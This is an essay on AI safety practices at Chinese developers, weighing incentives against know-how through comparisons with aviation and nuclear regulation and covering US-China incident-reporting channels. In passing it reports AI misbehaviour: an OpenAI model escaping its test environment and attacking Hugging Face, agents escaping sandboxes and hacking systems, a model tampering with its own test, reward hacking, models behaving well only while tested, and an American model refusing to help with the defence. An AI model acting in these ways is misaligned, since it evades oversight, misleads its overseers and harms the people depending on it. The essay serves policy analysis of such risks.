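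Chinese companies have published little about safety, which suggests that the commitments were not very demanding. In late 2025 none of the leading Chinese developers had published a safety policy, a document that sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model without documenting any safety tests, according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*. An October 2026 article on Chinese AI in SecurityLab, a Russian technology news site, reported that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Companies may have run tests that they did not publish, but customers and regulators abroad cannot give them credit for those.

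*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* proposes that Beijing make safety policies compulsory, which it could do under its existing powers. For instance, the Cyberspace Administration could ask companies for a safety policy and test results when they file a model. The industry's own commitments would then have a regulator's backing, as IATA's audit did once the FAA had endorsed it.

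### Customers abroad

Foreign customers could pressure Chinese developers to use shared techniques. Graylin and colleagues report that text chatbots earn little inside China and that a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. A bank in Brazil or a software company in Germany could refuse to buy access to a model that had not passed an agreed test, as SkyTeam refused airlines without IATA's audit.

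In August, the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition and stay out of Beijing's framework, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Under such a policy, a Chinese company would lose customers in countries that sided with the United States, however thoroughly it tested its models. The FAA's rating was a better incentive because a government could regain a lost rating by hiring inspectors and enforcing rules.

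Washington could offer to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, which was the most common request from Chinese contacts in Shanghai. Graylin suggests conditionally removing a few as a trial. If one condition were passing tests that both countries recognised, developers would gain something specific from being safe. Sceptics object that Washington would be giving up real technological advantage in return for goodwill. A company could also pass the tests once and then cut its safety staff, so it would have to repeat them regularly, as airlines repeat IATA's audit.

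Market pressure also applies only to products that companies sell. The FAA could reject an aircraft, but anyone abroad can download an open model and run it on their own computers.

### Who suffers from someone else's failure

Under Ding and Li's theory, strong companies help weak ones when an accident at one damages them all. But in the summer of 2026, an accident at an American company gave a Chinese company good publicity. An OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. When an American company's model refused to help with the defence, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu.

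Chinese AI developers have little commercial reason to help a careless competitor if customers can tell them apart and switch quickly. They may have more reason if foreigners see "Chinese AI" as a single product, as buyers in some countries did with Chinese dairy firms. All of them might then lose customers after a serious attack using one company's open model.

The government could also create a shared interest by penalising every company, as it did after Fukushima by suspending approvals of new reactors. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts had warned Beijing might soon regulate open models more tightly. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai said the same month that they felt no such pressure. If the strongest companies came to expect a general ban after the first disaster, they would have a reason to share their safety methods with the others.

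### Telling someone when things go wrong

China has a standard for responding to AI incidents. According to AI Safety in China, it covers three types: illegal or harmful content, data leaks and tampering, and cyberattacks on AI systems. Companies rank each incident at one of four levels based on the importance of the service, the business loss and the social harm. The standard does not explicitly cover a model that escapes its developers' control, but it sets up the communication channels needed to report such an incident.

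After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for telling each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". The agreement was a change for Beijing, which had at first refused to discuss the subject with the Biden administration, partly out of anger at export controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

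Neither government has said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also planned to exchange good practice on testing models before release, but that he gave no start date for the channel. If that exchange happens, it could become an official route for the kind of know-how that the FAA once passed to the CAAC.

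One proposal at the Shanghai conference was to agree on categories of incident, a form for reporting incidents and thresholds for urgency. It cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, though still enemies, set rules to help their navies avoid dangerous encounters.

Governments can alert each other only to incidents they know about. At Shanghai Airlines, the hard part was getting pilots to report mistakes that nobody else had seen. An engineer who notices that a model has tampered with its own test must also decide whether to report it, and a report may delay a launch that the whole company is waiting for. An alert channel to Washington doesn't protect that engineer or make unreported incidents easier to discover, and it might make a company more reluctant to tell Beijing about something embarrassing.

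### Companies that have started to act

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu, also called Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which it said was nearly as good at coding and hacking as the best public American models. Zhipu normally lets anyone download its models, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk and first gave access only to trusted partners. It also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

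Zhipu probably did not need foreign help with this. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model earlier in the year, and the idea of a staged release is as easy to copy as the idea of a coded lock. Methods for screening requests and training models to refuse some of them are also public.

Zhipu's incentives had changed more. It launched GLM-5.3 and a service that scans code for weaknesses on the same day, so it wanted customers to associate the model with defence. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. An attack using the new model within days of its release would have ruined that message. The delay also did Zhipu fairly little harm, since partners could use the model in the meantime.

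Other companies also took safety measures in the following weeks. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task. Later that month it reported that Moonshot had limited how much its Kimi models could help with cyberattacks. A department gives safety staff a budget and a manager, but the most important question is whether its head can delay a launch, as Yang could delay an aircraft delivery.

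These steps came soon after several alarming events. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers had all revealed cases of AI agents escaping from test environments and hacking into other systems. Xi had spoken about loss of control in July. As with the nuclear plants after Fukushima, the events gave developers both a reason to act and information about what to do, so the timing does not show which of the two led to the steps. Chinese models were also getting much better at hacking in those months, and a company has no reason to restrict an ability that its model lacks.

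In May 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Incentives could explain this pattern. Companies have more to lose from misuse, because a hacked ministry or bank will complain and the police may investigate, and they gain little from reducing a danger that customers cannot see and regulators do not test for. A lack of know-how could also explain it, since nobody in any country has a reliable way to prevent loss of control of a very capable model.

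### The case that know-how is the real limit

People who think know-how matters most can point to how hard the tests are. Prompting a finished model and scoring its answers is only a small part of the work. Testers also need to examine versions saved during training, record the model's internal activity and understand how safety training affects its other abilities. Much of this expertise is tacit, and Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-writers, argues that people acquire it by building large models and that outside testers cannot easily replicate it.

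Chinese guidance is vague where such expertise would help. On flaws that spread from open models, Framework 2.0 said only that developers should strengthen their assessments. Sheehan and Singer called this unsatisfying and judged that China's system for evaluating the most serious AI risks lagged behind America's. If a company were ordered to test for loss of control but had no staff who knew how, it might produce a reassuring but meaningless report. Chinese airlines would have faced a similar problem in the 1990s if the CAAC had demanded safe landings from captains who had never trained in a simulator.

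Some Chinese developers also say that American chip restrictions leave them too little computing power for testing. This is a lack of resources rather than of knowledge or incentives, although a company that cares about safety will cut testing later than one that doesn't.

However, Chinese specialists read foreign research closely and also do their own. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* found that one Chinese report cited a German study of attacks on chatbots and an international list of software weaknesses. Researchers in Shanghai built a test of whether models can attack realistic computer networks, and found in 2025 that none of seven leading models could get past real defences. A Peking University group found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping.

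The simplest omissions are the hardest to blame on ignorance. Publishing a safety policy or a list of tests takes no rare skill, and if DeepSeek could train v3.2, it could have run a published test on it. For ordinary precautions, then, the main gap seems to be incentives. For testing whether a model would deceive its developers, both the incentive and the knowledge seem to be missing, and American help might make a large difference to the few companies that already want to do it. ByteDance's new department or Zhipu's safety staff would be better places to start than a general seminar for the industry.

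### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

There is no agreed way to count AI accidents, so nobody can calculate a rate like the airlines'. The Chinese incident standard classes a large outbreak of AI-generated misinformation as a top-level incident, while an American laboratory would worry more about an agent that left its test environment. Nobody publishes the number of tasks that AI agents attempt, either. If one developer reports twelve escapes and another reports none, the first may have more dangerous agents, report more honestly, or run more tasks. Leaders who wanted to hold an official to account, as China's did with Yang, would have no figure to judge by.

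Some harms may also stay hidden. Unlike an aircraft, a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. When criminals use an open model, investigators may never learn which one it was. When harms stay hidden, developers have less reason to take care. Suppose a two-week delay for testing would cost a company $5 million and lower the chance of a serious attack with its model by five percentage points. If an attack would cost the company $200 million, the delay saves it $10 million on average and is worthwhile. But if investigators could trace only one attack in five to the right model, the expected saving would fall to $2 million, less than the cost of the delay, and the company would do better to release at once.

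A regulator that finds a fault in an airliner can ground every aircraft of that type until mechanics fix it, but no one can recall an open-weight model. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that no developer can update every copy. Punishment after an accident is therefore less useful than in aviation, and checks before release matter more. Zhipu's delay matters because a company can still fix a model that only its partners are using.

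In AI, the United States would be advising a competitor, whereas Boeing hoped to sell aircraft to the airlines it trained. In May 2026 Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then spread them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted there would be talks if China were ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that American safety advice was meant to keep China behind. Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin they doubted Washington would keep an agreement.

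Nuclear regulators avoided some of this suspicion by working through the IAEA, whose standards belonged to no single supplier. Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts suggested, without prompting, a similar international standard for AI safety tests. An organization that both governments accept would need to host it. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, has 29 founding members, but none is a major Western democracy.
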